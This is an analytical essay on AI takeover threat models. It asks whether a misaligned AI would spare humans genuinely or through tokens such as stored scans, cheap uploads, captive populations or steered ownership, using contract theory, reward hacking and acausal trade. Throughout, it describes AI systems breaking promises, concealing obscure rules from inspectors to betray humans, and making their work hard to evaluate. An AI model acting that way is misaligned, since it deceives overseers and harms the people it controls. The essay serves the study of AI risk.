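# Would a misaligned AI's reasons for sparing humans require genuine fulfilment or only a token?

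## What would count as sparing humans in name only?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. Much of the writing on takeover asks whether humans would survive one by a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals are not those its makers intended. Some writers think such an AI might have a reason to let people live, or to leave them part of what it has gained, which raises the question of how much that reason would require it to do. The AI could keep people alive and free, or it could record their brains, store the recordings and count that as sparing them.

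Governments and companies could agree in advance that whoever builds the most powerful AI will share the proceeds, which in the long run might include the resources of other stars and galaxies. But the agreement would bind only its signatories, and the eventual winner may be an AI that never signed it.

A promise from the AI might not help either. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a young AI still weak enough for humans to shut down. The AI asks for permission to grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In return it offers to devote a significant fraction of the universe's resources to a future that humans would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans should refuse, because the grown AI would lack anything like human honour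 and nobody could punish it for breaking its word. Humans also cannot read an AI's mind well enough to tell beforehand which promises it will keep. They add that even if training left the AI with some preference for keeping promises, free and flourishing people would almost surely not be the best way to satisfy it.

An AI with no reason to spare humans would probably kill them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere for energy because it could. If the AI enclosed the Sun in energy collectors, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, so leaving them free would be risky for the AI.

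Human survival therefore depends on the AI having some positive reason to spare people, and there are four main candidates. The first is acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate or affect each other cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other does. A distant civilisation that values human survival might reward the AI for it in this way. The second is simulation deterrence, in which the AI spares humans because it might be in a simulation whose makers reward good behaviour or withhold reward for bad. The third is reputation, which matters if the AI expects to meet other AIs or aliens who will judge from its treatment of humans how it would treat them. Finally, the AI may care slightly about humans for their own sake, although researchers dispute how likely this is and what such care would look like.

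Each of these reasons depends on how someone reacts to the AI's conduct. That judge may be a trading partner, a simulator, another AI or an alien civilisation. Where the reason is kindness, the AI judges its own conduct by its values. The minimal sufficient act is the treatment of humans that requires the AI to give up the least while still earning the judge's full reward.

### Seven outcomes

Between killing everyone and handing over a galaxy there is a wide range of things an AI could do. Seven of them cover most of the range, in rough order of cost to the AI:

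1. Stored scans: the AI records people's brains and never runs the recordings.
2. Cheap uploads: the AI runs such recordings as minds in a virtual environment, using as little hardware as it can.
3. A captive population: the AI keeps a small group of people alive in a shelter or a zoo and uses the rest of the planet for its own purposes.
4. Altered or imitation humans: the AI changes people so that they approve of it, or replaces them with human-like things that report contentment.
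5. A steered title: humans legally own a large share of future resources, and the AI decides in practice what happens to it.
6. A free Earth: human society continues on a habitable planet and runs its own affairs.
7. A controlled share: humans hold a large share of future resources and decide for themselves how to use it.

Fulfilment is genuine when existing people stay alive, are not altered without informed consent, and are free to direct their lives and use their share. It is a token when the AI meets some wording of "sparing humans" or "giving them a share" but leaves out most of what humans would value in it. By this standard, the stored scans, the captive population, the altered or imitation humans and the steered title are tokens. Leaving humans a free Earth genuinely fulfils a promise to spare them, but if the AI promised them a thousand galaxies, giving them only Earth would break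 nearly all of that promise.

Writers on AI risk have taken these tokens seriously. In the discussion under his post, Soares calls it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to alien trading partners. In *Message to Any Future AI*, which he hopes future AIs will read, Turchin (2021) asks an AI that must kill humanity to do so reversibly, by freezing brains or at least scanning them, so that it could rebuild the people later. A stored scan keeps that possibility open, but the person scanned is not living a life until someone uses the scan to rebuild them.

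In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt points out that an AI with an extremely small motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while the humans survive in a shelter, having lost almost everything they had lived for.

A reader replying to Greenblatt expects that if some goal concerning humans did survive into the AI's values, it would lead the AI to create crude simulated people who praise its work around the clock. Soares draws a related analogy with conservation. Humans who set out to preserve the natural world might well change it deeply, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way, changing it to suit its own taste, would end up with a facsimile, which Soares does not count as survival.

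A superintelligence could leave the deeds in human hands and supply all the advice, machinery and information the owners relied on, so that they always chose the use it preferred. The nearest historical parallel is one Yudkowsky and Soares recall, in which Native American tribes made treaties with European colonists and lost the land once the colonists wanted it and the tribes could no longer resist. (In other cases, they add, the Europeans mostly kept the deal, and some of those tribes are still around.) The parallel is imperfect because the colonists who took the land broke their treaties openly, which a superintelligence might never need to do.

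The contested case is an AI that keeps humans only as uploads, which take few resources to run. Someone who believes that a person survives as a running copy of their brain may count a good life in a virtual world as a real life, and perhaps a longer and safer one than a body allows. Others believe that a copy is a different being, or that software feels nothing, and they will think the human has died and been replaced by a machine that talks like a human. David Matolcsi takes a middle position in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), which proposes that people in a successful future simulate AI takeovers and reward the AIs that behave well. He would give ten planets to an AI that left humans alive and free on Earth, but two to an AI that killed everyone's body and ran the uploads, and only if he were assured that the copies have qualia, the felt qualities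 of experience, similar to those of physical people.

Uploading could be a token even for people who would gladly be uploaded under better conditions. An upload depends on whoever runs the hardware for everything, and the AI could run it slowly, in poor detail or in a bare environment.

### A definition of death that excludes some tokens

Greenblatt's estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill uses a definition of death that tries to rule out sparing humans in name only. A person counts as dead if the AI modifies them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as death, or worse. They also count as dead if a modification effectively makes them an extremely different person, for instance by giving them wildly different preferences. He has in mind cases such as an AI that rewires everybody's brain to approve of it.

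Uploading someone also counts as death unless they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. They may object simply because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards.

He counts humanity as extinct if the takeover causes every human in this universe to die, in the sense just given, within 300 years. Human-like beings that the AI creates later do not count as survivors if they have no real connection to people now living. He also does not count humans as victims if they choose, with full information, to end their lives or turn themselves into something very inhuman.

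These clauses deal well with altered and imitation humans. A rewired person counts as dead, however content they say they are, and creating happy replicas does not bring anyone back. A scan that the AI takes by force and never runs would presumably also fail to count as sparing someone, since only data remains of the person. For uploads that take few resources, the definition depends on whether the person consented and how they are treated afterwards, which is a more useful test than whether uploads are people.

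The definition is also weakest on consent. Someone choosing between uploading and a boiling planet may well agree to upload, and the definition does not settle whether that agreement is enough. What a person would accept "on reflection" has to be predicted, and after a takeover the AI would make that prediction.

A definition designed to count deaths does not rule out keeping humans as healthy prisoners, or leaving them as owners of property that somebody else runs. That is not a fault in the definition, and Greenblatt says separately that living people could meet fates as bad as death or worse. But it makes "nobody died" a much weaker condition than genuine fulfilment. Turchin asks for more in his account of "minimal benevolence", which includes freedom, an end to unbearable suffering and a ban on rewriting people's minds against their will. He also requires that most people now living would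 agree that the resulting world is benevolent. He offers these conditions as hints rather than rules, and asks the AI to respect them without looking for loopholes.

### What the outcomes would cost

An AI choosing among these outcomes would consider the resources each requires, and matter is the natural measure. Turchin allows ten tons of material per person for a habitat in space, so all of humanity would need about 100 billion tons. The Earth weighs 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the easily reachable solid material in the inner Solar System. The habitat would therefore use less than one part in 100 billion of that material. A small group would need a base of several thousand tons or less, and storing only information about humans would take a few milligrams. Leaving the whole Earth alone would deny the AI by far the most matter, although Turchin notes that the Earth's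 strong gravity may make it a worse mine than the asteroids.

A victorious AI with ambitions beyond the Solar System would lose far more from even a brief delay in expanding than from leaving the Earth alone. Space is expanding, and each year some distant galaxies pass the point beyond which nothing sent from here could reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach and that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. That is three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second. On those figures, the AI would lose more matter in a millionth of a second of delay than the entire Earth contains. If it gave up the Sun as well, it would lose one star, which is as much as it would lose in less than a thousandth of a second of delay.

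Sparing humans delays an AI's expansion into space because the fastest way to start is to turn the Earth into a factory for space probes. Industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate, perhaps even boiling the oceans, and would consume the biosphere for energy and raw material. An AI that works around humans launches its probes later, so it arrives everywhere later, and the galaxies at the edge of its reach move out of range.

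Greenblatt expects that keeping physical humans alive would slow the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Preserving the Earth would require more, but he estimates that it would still take probably under one billionth of the resources the AI could reach in the long run. Keeping humans only as uploads would take perhaps one trillionth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a comment under Soares's post, had earlier estimated the gain from killing humans at between one billionth and one trillionth. He too thought a month's delay more likely than a year's, and he considered the energy in the biosphere negligible by comparison.

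Dividing these fractions by Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year converts them into delays, as shown below.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| a little under two days | one trillionth |
| one month | one part in 60 billion |
| one year | one part in 5 billion |
| five years | one billionth |
| one million years | one part in 5,000 |

Waiting a full year would thus use up only a fifth of Greenblatt's billionth. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) had already used the same rate to argue that humanity has no need to rush into space, because the relative loss is what matters. His reasoning also applies to an AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity. It assumes the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that a different model would require a new calculation.

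Matolcsi cites Ord's figure and then adds a second source of loss, alien civilisations that expand towards the Earth and claim territory while the AI waits. He argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have taken the Earth already, so a year's delay loses the AI at most one part in 100 million. That is fifty times Ord's figure and ten times Greenblatt's ceiling, so the claim that the AI would lose under a billionth by leaving the Earth free is less secure if such aliens exist and the delay is closer to a year than a month. Matolcsi also suggests that the AI could avoid most of the loss by building its first industries on Mars, or by spending the time on problems that a careful AI would want to solve before launching anything.

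These numbers are informal judgements about an industrial process nobody has designed, and Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative. They also apply only to an AI whose power is already secure. During the takeover, killing large numbers of people may improve the AI's chance of winning, and a tiny motive to spare them would not stop it. Christiano observes that if several AIs are fighting for control, a few days' lead gains nothing for them as a group but may win one of them a much larger share. Greenblatt adds the case of an impatient AI, which would value a month now far more than the galaxies it would lose. He also thinks it possible, though unlikely, that an AI would have a very small wish to keep humans alive and never get around to acting on it.

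A misaligned AI could stop a free human population from building a rival AI by assigning several superintelligent police to every human. One commenter under Soares's post reckons that these police would use few resources compared with the food and energy the humans need anyway.

If humans control a share of future resources, the AI gives up that whole share. One thousandth of all future resources is a million times Greenblatt's upper limit on what the AI would give up to spare the whole Earth. Even a much smaller fraction can be a large gift. Turchin asks for one millionth, which would be the energy of about 100,000 stars if the AI commanded a galaxy. But if humans only hold title to a share and the AI steers it towards its own ends, the AI can grant a share of the same size and give up almost nothing.

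Leaving Earth free and running humans as uploads would each take so few resources that a very weak reason could be enough for an AI to do either, which is why Greenblatt thinks it more likely than not that some humans would survive. But by his figures, the uploads may take a thousandth of the resources that leaving Earth free would. If the judge rewards both equally, an AI that cares only about the reward will choose the uploads. If the judge would be equally satisfied with a few milligrams of stored data, the AI will store the data instead of running the uploads.

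## How strict must a check be before a token stops paying?

An AI that spares humans only for the sake of a reward would not always choose the cheapest token, because the judge might reject it and pay nothing. The AI would have to weigh what the token saves against the chance of losing the reward. Five quantities settle the choice:

- g is what genuine fulfilment costs the AI.
- t is what the token costs the AI.
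- R is the judge's reward.
- pG is the chance, as the AI sees it, that genuine fulfilment earns the reward.
- pT is the chance that the token earns it.

Costs and rewards here are fractions of all the resources the AI could reach, so a cost of 0.1 means giving up a tenth of everything. On average, genuine fulfilment brings the AI pG × R − g and the token brings it pT × R − t. Doing nothing for humans brings it zero. Genuine fulfilment therefore beats the token only if

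(pG − pT) × R > g − t

and beats doing nothing only if

pG × R > g.

The left side of the first condition is the extra reward the AI can expect from fulfilling the promise in substance, and the right side is the extra cost of doing so. Similarly, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) assume in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that a worker chooses the efforts that maximize expected pay minus the personal cost of making them.

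The two conditions assume that the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and does not mind risk. An AI that needed only one galaxy would lose very little that it valued by giving away the others, so g would be close to zero even if it had promised a large share.

The AI's estimate of its chance of being rewarded, whether for genuine fulfilment or for a token, includes its doubt that a judge exists. If it thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that anyone will reward it, genuine fulfilment can be at most one percentage point more likely than a token to earn the reward, however carefully the judge would check.

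The strictness of the check matters only when a token is worth offering, meaning that its chance of passing times the reward (pT × R) exceeds the resources it uses (t). Below that point the AI would rather do nothing than offer the token, and the judge only has to make up for the resources that genuine fulfilment uses. But a token can be worth offering even if it rarely passes. If it uses one trillionth of the AI's resources and the reward is one hundred-millionth, a token that passes once in 10,000 attempts already breaks even.

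### A free Earth and a tenth of everything

Suppose the AI only has to leave humans a free Earth. On Greenblatt's estimates for Redwood Research, this would take at most about one billionth of the AI's resources, while a token consisting of unwanted uploads would take about one trillionth. The token therefore saves at most about one billionth of the AI's resources, so genuine fulfilment is the better choice for the AI if it raises the expected reward by more than that.

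A judge offering ten billionths could make genuine fulfilment the AI's better option even with a poor check. Genuine fulfilment would only have to be ten percentage points more likely than the token to earn the reward. If the judge rewarded uploads half the time, the AI would still prefer to leave the Earth free as long as the judge rewarded a free Earth more than 60% of the time.

Now suppose that the AI promised humans a tenth of all resources and is considering leaving them only the Earth. Here g is 0.1 and t is one billionth. The token would let the AI keep almost the entire tenth, so genuine fulfilment has to raise the expected reward by about a tenth of everything the AI has, which is 100 million times more than in the first case. The judge offering ten billionths cannot change this decision, even if it catches every token.

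The table shows roughly how large the reward must be, depending on how much likelier genuine fulfilment is to earn it.

| pG − pT | Reward needed for a free Earth | Reward needed for a tenth of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | one billionth | one tenth |
| 50 points | two billionths | one fifth |
| 10 points | ten billionths | as much as the AI has |
| 1 point | 100 billionths | ten times as much as the AI has |
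| 0.1 points | one millionth | 100 times as much as the AI has |

A weak check may therefore be enough to secure a free Earth but not a large share of everything. A judge who wants only the Earth spared can make up for an inaccurate check by offering a slightly larger reward, but if the judge wants a tenth of everything, the same inaccuracy may mean the reward has to exceed all the resources the AI has.

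Even a perfect check cannot make up for a reward that is too small. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi accepts Soares's point that future humans could not persuade an AI to hand over half the universe by giving its simulated copies less than half. He therefore asks for only one planet and offers more than one in return.

The estimate of one billionth could be too low if alien rivals are expanding towards the Earth or if the AI is impatient. But even if leaving the Earth free meant giving up one millionth of everything, the required gap in expected reward would still be 100,000 times smaller than the gap needed for a tenth.

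Reducing the resources a token requires hardly changes these results. In both cases t is already tiny compared with g, so an AI that replaced uploads with a few milligrams of stored data would save almost nothing more. A judge does gain something by accepting only tokens that require a lot of resources. If the smallest token that could pass required half the resources of a free Earth, the required gap in expected reward would fall by half.

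The AI will choose genuine fulfilment only if it does better that way than with any token, and a judge may detect some tokens better than others. Suppose a judge offers ten billionths, always rewards a free Earth and never rewards stored scans, but mistakes a captive population for a free one 95% of the time. Genuine fulfilment is then only five percentage points more likely than captivity to earn the reward. That difference is worth half a billionth to the AI, so it will confine everyone if doing so saves it more than that.

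### Three ways a token can pass

A token is most attractive when it is almost as likely as genuine fulfilment to earn the reward. This can happen because the judge cannot see the difference, does not care about it, or cares but gives the same reward anyway.

Some tokens are hard to detect. If humans hold title to a thousand galaxies but an AI steers all their decisions, an outside observer might find nothing wrong. Contracts raise a similar difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain that a contract cannot usefully depend on facts that nobody can observe, or on facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify. A population's captivity would be a fact of the second kind if the captives knew about it but a judge could not confirm it, and better inspection would help in that case.

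A stricter check makes no difference if the judge is satisfied with the token. An alien collector who wants human brain states for their information has no reason to offer more for living people. A reader replying to Greenblatt argues that aliens' kindness would protect humans only if it were very specific. The aliens would have to be sad about humans not existing, and a trillion happy beings somewhere else would have to be no consolation. Aliens who wanted there to be many happy minds might be just as content with happy replicas. The same problem arises if the judge is the AI itself and it values a crude imitation of human approval, because it already knows exactly what it has made and likes it.

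A judge may also prefer genuine fulfilment but fail to act on that preference. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) gives the example of tips. A seller who knows she will receive a tip of 15% to 20% largely regardless of how well she performs has only a limited incentive to perform well, even though the customer would like her to. An AI would likewise have only a limited incentive to treat humans well if the civilisation judging it deplored their treatment but still gave it the full reward.

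Hart and Moore also describe the opposite failure. If the two parties will never meet again, the customer can save money by claiming good service was bad and withholding the tip. A judge tempted in the same way would reduce pG, so the AI could not count on a reward even if it left humans free. To avoid both problems, the judge has to commit beforehand to a reward that depends on how the AI treats people, as Matolcsi does when he offers more for free humans than for uploads.

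### Paying for what the judge can measure

So far the judge has decided only whether to give a reward. A judge might instead set the size of the reward in proportion to something it can count, such as the number of people alive. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse this situation, and their results suggest that such a judge could make matters worse.

Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A factory that pays workers per item has a similar problem if nobody checks the quality of the items or the condition of the machines.

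Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a strong version of the result for a contractor who renovates a house. The contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things she can't measure, such as courtesy, helpful advice and care over details. The job is worth nothing to her if he puts no attention into the unmeasured work. An hour of either kind of work tires him equally. If she pays any bonus for finishing on time, he spends no time on the unmeasured work, because it earns him nothing extra. She therefore does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus.

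A judge that rewarded the AI for each living human would put it in the contractor's position. The AI would produce living humans with as few resources as possible, presumably in confinement, and would devote nothing to their freedom. A larger reward would lead to more confined people. The reward could even make people worse off, if the AI was slightly inclined to let them live freely but would gain more by farming them.

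The fixed fee works for the homeowner because Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point. The contractor will therefore do a certain amount for no extra pay and is happy to spend that time however the homeowner asks. An AI that cares nothing for humans has no such willingness, so it would do nothing for them if its reward did not depend on its conduct.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same theory to AI systems. They divide the quality of an AI's work into several dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only some. The AI gives each dimension a weight that depends on three things:

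- w is how much the AI's designer values the dimension.
- r is how much the evaluation rewards it.
- λ (lambda) is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives the AI's behaviour.

A dimension that the evaluation covers receives the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, while one outside it receives only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that an AI with limited resources will put less effort into the uncovered dimensions than the designer would want, except where the ideal effort is already zero.

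If λ is 0.9, the AI gives a dimension the judge does not check a tenth of the weight the designer would give it. The model requires λ to be less than one, so the AI always has some internal concern for what the designer wants. An AI that shared none of the judge's values would have λ equal to one, the limit that the model excludes, and would give no weight to anything the judge does not check. If the judge checked that people were alive but not that they were free, such an AI would have no motive to protect their freedom.

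These mathematical results depend on their assumptions. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the model does not apply if the evaluation covers every dimension of quality, or if the AI does not respond to evaluation. They also note that effort on a covered dimension may improve an uncovered one. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that rewarding teachers for teaching basic skills does more good if teaching those skills makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking. A judge could use this by looking for something that is easier for a free society to produce than a captive one, such as long and unpredictable public arguments. A superintelligence might be able to fake these arguments, but the check would still rule out tokens that lacked convincing ones.

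A single score can reflect many things at once, which makes one of Wang and Huang's arguments less convincing. They claim that an evaluator who gives a single overall score covers only one dimension, because the score compresses everything into one number. But an all-or-nothing reward would work if the judge based it on whether people were alive, unaltered, free and in control of their share, although the judge would have difficulty finding these things out.

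That difficulty may grow with the AI's abilities. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an AI will use some of its resources to make its work harder to evaluate, for example by producing results too complex for the evaluator to assess. They give only a partial argument for this.

### The letter and the spirit of a contract

People often do more than a contract can force them to, which might seem a reason to hope that an AI would too. Hart and Moore distinguish perfunctory performance, which stays within the letter of a contract, from consummate performance, which also honours its spirit. In their model, a court can enforce only perfunctory performance. For example, a court can establish whether a wedding caterer provided food, but it cannot judge the quality of the cake.

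A token is a perfunctory way of fulfilling a commitment. For example, an AI that promised to keep humans alive would satisfy the wording of its promise by keeping a few hundred of them in a shelter.

Hart and Moore's caterer bakes a good cake because it costs her about the same as a bad one, and she may even enjoy it. Hart and Moore assume that people in this position will honour the spirit of a contract if they get what they feel it entitles them to. Someone who feels cheated will hold back, and will do more damage the more aggrieved they feel. The caterer might use cheaper ingredients, refuse to talk through the customer's last-minute worries or "work to rule", doing exactly what the contract says and no more.

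The assumption about costs means that g − t in the test above is close to zero, so even a very weak motive is enough for the AI to choose genuine fulfilment over a token. A free Earth comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. It would take only about a billionth of the AI's resources more than uploads would, and a slight goodwill towards humans might be enough for that. Giving humans a tenth of all resources would need a much stronger motive, just as few caterers who take trouble over the icing would also give the customer a tenth of their wealth.

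A misaligned AI may lack even the caterer's goodwill. Hart and Moore call their assumptions about human feelings strong, and say that no single experiment supports exactly what they assume. Those assumptions are about people who care about being treated fairly, and a misaligned AI might not care about that.

Human contracts also get a great deal of support from outside their terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and does not mention a vase standing in the way. She walks around the vase because, if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. A robot with a reward for moving boxes and no penalty for breaking vases would knock it over.

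After a takeover, no court could order the AI to pay damages, and humans would have no future business to withhold from it. An AI without human feelings would also feel no shame. Hart and Moore remark that even perfunctory performance may need legal enforcement, so humans could not rely on receiving even the token without a judge offering some reward.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a firm can also encourage work it cannot measure by restricting its employees' other activities, such as selling a competitor's products. Nobody could restrict an AI in this way once it had gained effectively all power.

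Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves call the lessons of contract theory "more speculative" for an AI that can manipulate humans or rewrite its own reward. The basic calculation is less speculative than the rest of the analogy, because it requires only that the AI compare the rewards it expects with what it would give up to get them.

A customer who pays for a cake also eats it, and can tell whether it is good even if no court can. After a takeover, the humans would find out whether they were really free, but the reward would come from an outside judge, whoever that was. The humans' experience would influence the AI only if the judge could learn about it and cared enough to change the reward. An AI that controlled every message leaving the Earth could decide what the judge heard.

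## What would an acausal trading partner pay for?

In an acausal trade, an AI gains nothing by controlling every message that leaves Earth, because its partner never receives any. The partner may be in a galaxy too far away for any signal to arrive, or in another branch of reality. It has to predict how the AI treats humans, and the AI has to predict whether the partner will reciprocate.

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible, which is the stock example of a goal that has nothing to do with people. Far away there is a civilisation that wants the humans on Earth to survive. A trade between them would work like this:

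1. The civilisation considers which AIs might take over planets like the Earth, and what those AIs would want.
2. It predicts what an AI that wants paperclips would do with its humans if it expected payment for sparing them.
3. If it predicts that the AI will spare them, it makes paperclips in its own territory. Otherwise it makes none.
4. The AI considers which civilisations are likely to exist and predicts that some of them follow this rule.
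5. The AI spares the humans, because it expects this to result in more paperclips overall.

The AI never sees the paperclips it has earned, so the trade only works if it cares about paperclips wherever they are. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal would gain nothing from them. A partner would have to give that AI its reward inside a simulation, which Matolcsi regards as basically the same trade.

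### A payment that depends on conduct

Soares accepts that such trades are possible in principle but thinks people expect far too much of them. The AI will cooperate only if cooperating gets it more of what it wants, so the partner's payment has to depend on what the AI will really do.

Soares illustrates this with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, one box holds $1,000, and a predictor puts $1 million in a second box only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that takes such predictions into account leaves the $1,000. In his variant, the predictor fills both boxes whatever it expects, so the same agent takes both.

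The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. With these prizes, leaving the $1,000 is worthwhile on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At that accuracy, someone who leaves the $1,000 is 0.1 percentage points more likely to get the million than someone who takes it, and 0.1% of $1 million is $1,000. This is the test from the previous section, with the million as the reward and the $1,000 as what the AI gives up.

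Humans who release an AI in return for a promise would probably fail even this undemanding test. Suppose they have locked the AI in a box, and it offers them half the universe to let it out. They study its code, understand some of it and guess there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. On average that would bring them a quarter of the universe, which sounds better than what a rival's AI would give them, so they let it out. But many AIs that would break the promise look the same to them, and they would have released any of those too. Since their decision did not depend on whether this AI would keep its promise, the AI has no reason to keep it.

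The AI could design itself to exploit this weakness. In Soares's example, it adds a few parts to its mind that are too obscure for human inspectors to understand. Most of the mind looks trustworthy, so the inspectors let the AI out. An alien superintelligence examines the same mind and understands the obscure parts, which contain a rule to cooperate only with those who know the password "potato". The alien gives the password and gets an honest partner. The AI betrays the humans, who never noticed the rule.

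The AI has then taken the humans' half of the universe and can still trade with anyone who can inspect it. Soares admits that the extra parts might put off partners who could barely understand the AI even without them, and he does not know how much concealment would be worthwhile. But he doubts that many aliens would refuse to trade on principle, or that trading with them would be worth more to the AI than half the universe.

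Asking for less would not help the humans much. Soares expects that a superintelligence willing to use a star's worth of resources to study its makers could become almost certain that they had not looked in the right place. It would then refuse to give them even one star. If he is right, the humans who sign an agreement with the AI cannot give it a reason to honour the agreement, and the reason has to come from a partner who can predict what the AI will do.

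### How a partner could check

Game theorists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which two computer programs that can read each other's code play the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, observes that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that others can read and compare. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, explains that Tennenholtz has both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

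This solution is too fragile for an AI and an alien civilisation, which would not have identical code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies would stop cooperating if someone added an irrelevant comment to one of them.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that looks for a proof instead of a copy of itself. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, rather than getting stuck waiting for each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

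If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is then provable, so both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

No opponent can cheat FairBot, provided the arithmetic it reasons with is sound. Barasz and colleagues also prove that programs of this general type respond only to how an opponent behaves, not to how its code is written. An AI could not fool a partner like this with a staged display. If it planned to show observers a happy city and keep everyone else in cells, the partner would predict the cells too.

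But in these games there are only two possible actions, and everyone knows which counts as cooperating. After a takeover, the AI could do many different things with humans, and the partner would have to decide which to reward. If it tracked only whether humans were alive, it would treat a free Earth and a well-kept zoo as the same action. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponents' code and respond identically to any two opponents that act alike. That makes cooperation less fragile, but a partner that described the AI's actions too coarsely would overlook differences that matter to humans.

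Some tokens would probably be easier to predict than others. An AI that means to confine humanity has to plan the confinement, and a partner able to follow its reasoning would find the plan. It is harder to recognise a token in which humans formally own a share but the AI's advice steers how they use it. To tell whether the humans really controlled their share, the partner would have to predict what they would have chosen without that advice, which requires a good model of humans as well as of the AI.

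Modelling the AI well takes resources, which affects how honest the AI has to be. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and the company split. If it defects, the company takes all $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she leaves her money in the bank.

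They then let Alice pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. This makes another outcome stable, in which the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six, trusting it blindly otherwise. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. The AI still defects occasionally because, if it never did, Alice would stop paying to simulate it. If the simulation cost only $1,000, by the same calculation the AI would defect 1% of the time, although Alice would simulate it no more often. A partner that needs few resources to predict the AI should therefore receive fewer tokens than one that needs many.

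The example is less reassuring for two reasons. Alice may still expect the worst and walk away without checking, because that outcome is also stable. And Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either never learns that Alice has simulated it or cannot react if it does.

An honest AI might also get nothing in return. Barasz and colleagues show that programs like FairBot have limited predictive power and can fail to cooperate with a sufficiently complicated opponent, even one that would have cooperated. They call their setup artificial because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Acausal traders don't exchange code, so each has to reconstruct the other from general knowledge.

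Soares objects that surviving humans in another branch would not know whether the AI that killed their relatives wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that they could simulate how civilisations like ours build AIs and learn how often each goal occurs. If they pay for paperclips and obelisks in those proportions, every AI can expect its fair share of the payments.

Soares at first doubted that the survivors could make their sample realistic enough. He compared real histories to thin, wiggly curves on a disc, where it is easy to pick a point on the disc but hard to pick one on a curve. He withdrew the objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, and now accepts that AIs should take the trade as long as they cannot predict any difference in values between the real AIs and the sampled ones.

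Such a buyer would be trading for how a type of AI behaves. An individual AI could not cheat unnoticed, because the reasoning that leads it to offer only a token would lead the sampled AIs to do the same.

### Cooperation without checking

In 2017, Oesterheld proposed that agents across a multiverse could cooperate without checking on one another, because their choices are correlated. The underlying idea is older. Barasz and colleagues quote a version in which two equally rational players face the same prisoner's dilemma and will therefore make the same choice. They get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate, so each should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality".

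In a large enough universe, an AI may have many counterparts that reason as it does but have different goals. If it decides to help them achieve their goals, this is evidence that they are helping it achieve its own.

Giving these partners a token would not get the AI what it wants from the trade. If an AI that wants paperclips gives its partners a poor imitation of what they want, it should expect them to fill their galaxies with poor imitations of paperclips. It would do better to find out what they value and supply that. If some of them value the freedom of living humans, keeping humans in a zoo would not be enough. But the AI would also have to serve its other partners, so humans could expect only as much as the partners who care about them would ask for.

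Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, "to say the least", whether having similar minds is enough to justify cooperating. An AI could also choose a more selective rule, dealing honestly with partners who can check what it does and cheating those who can't. If it can check what its partners do, counterparts following the same rule would still deal honestly with it, so it would lose nothing by cheating the weaker ones. The AI with the hidden password follows a rule of this kind.

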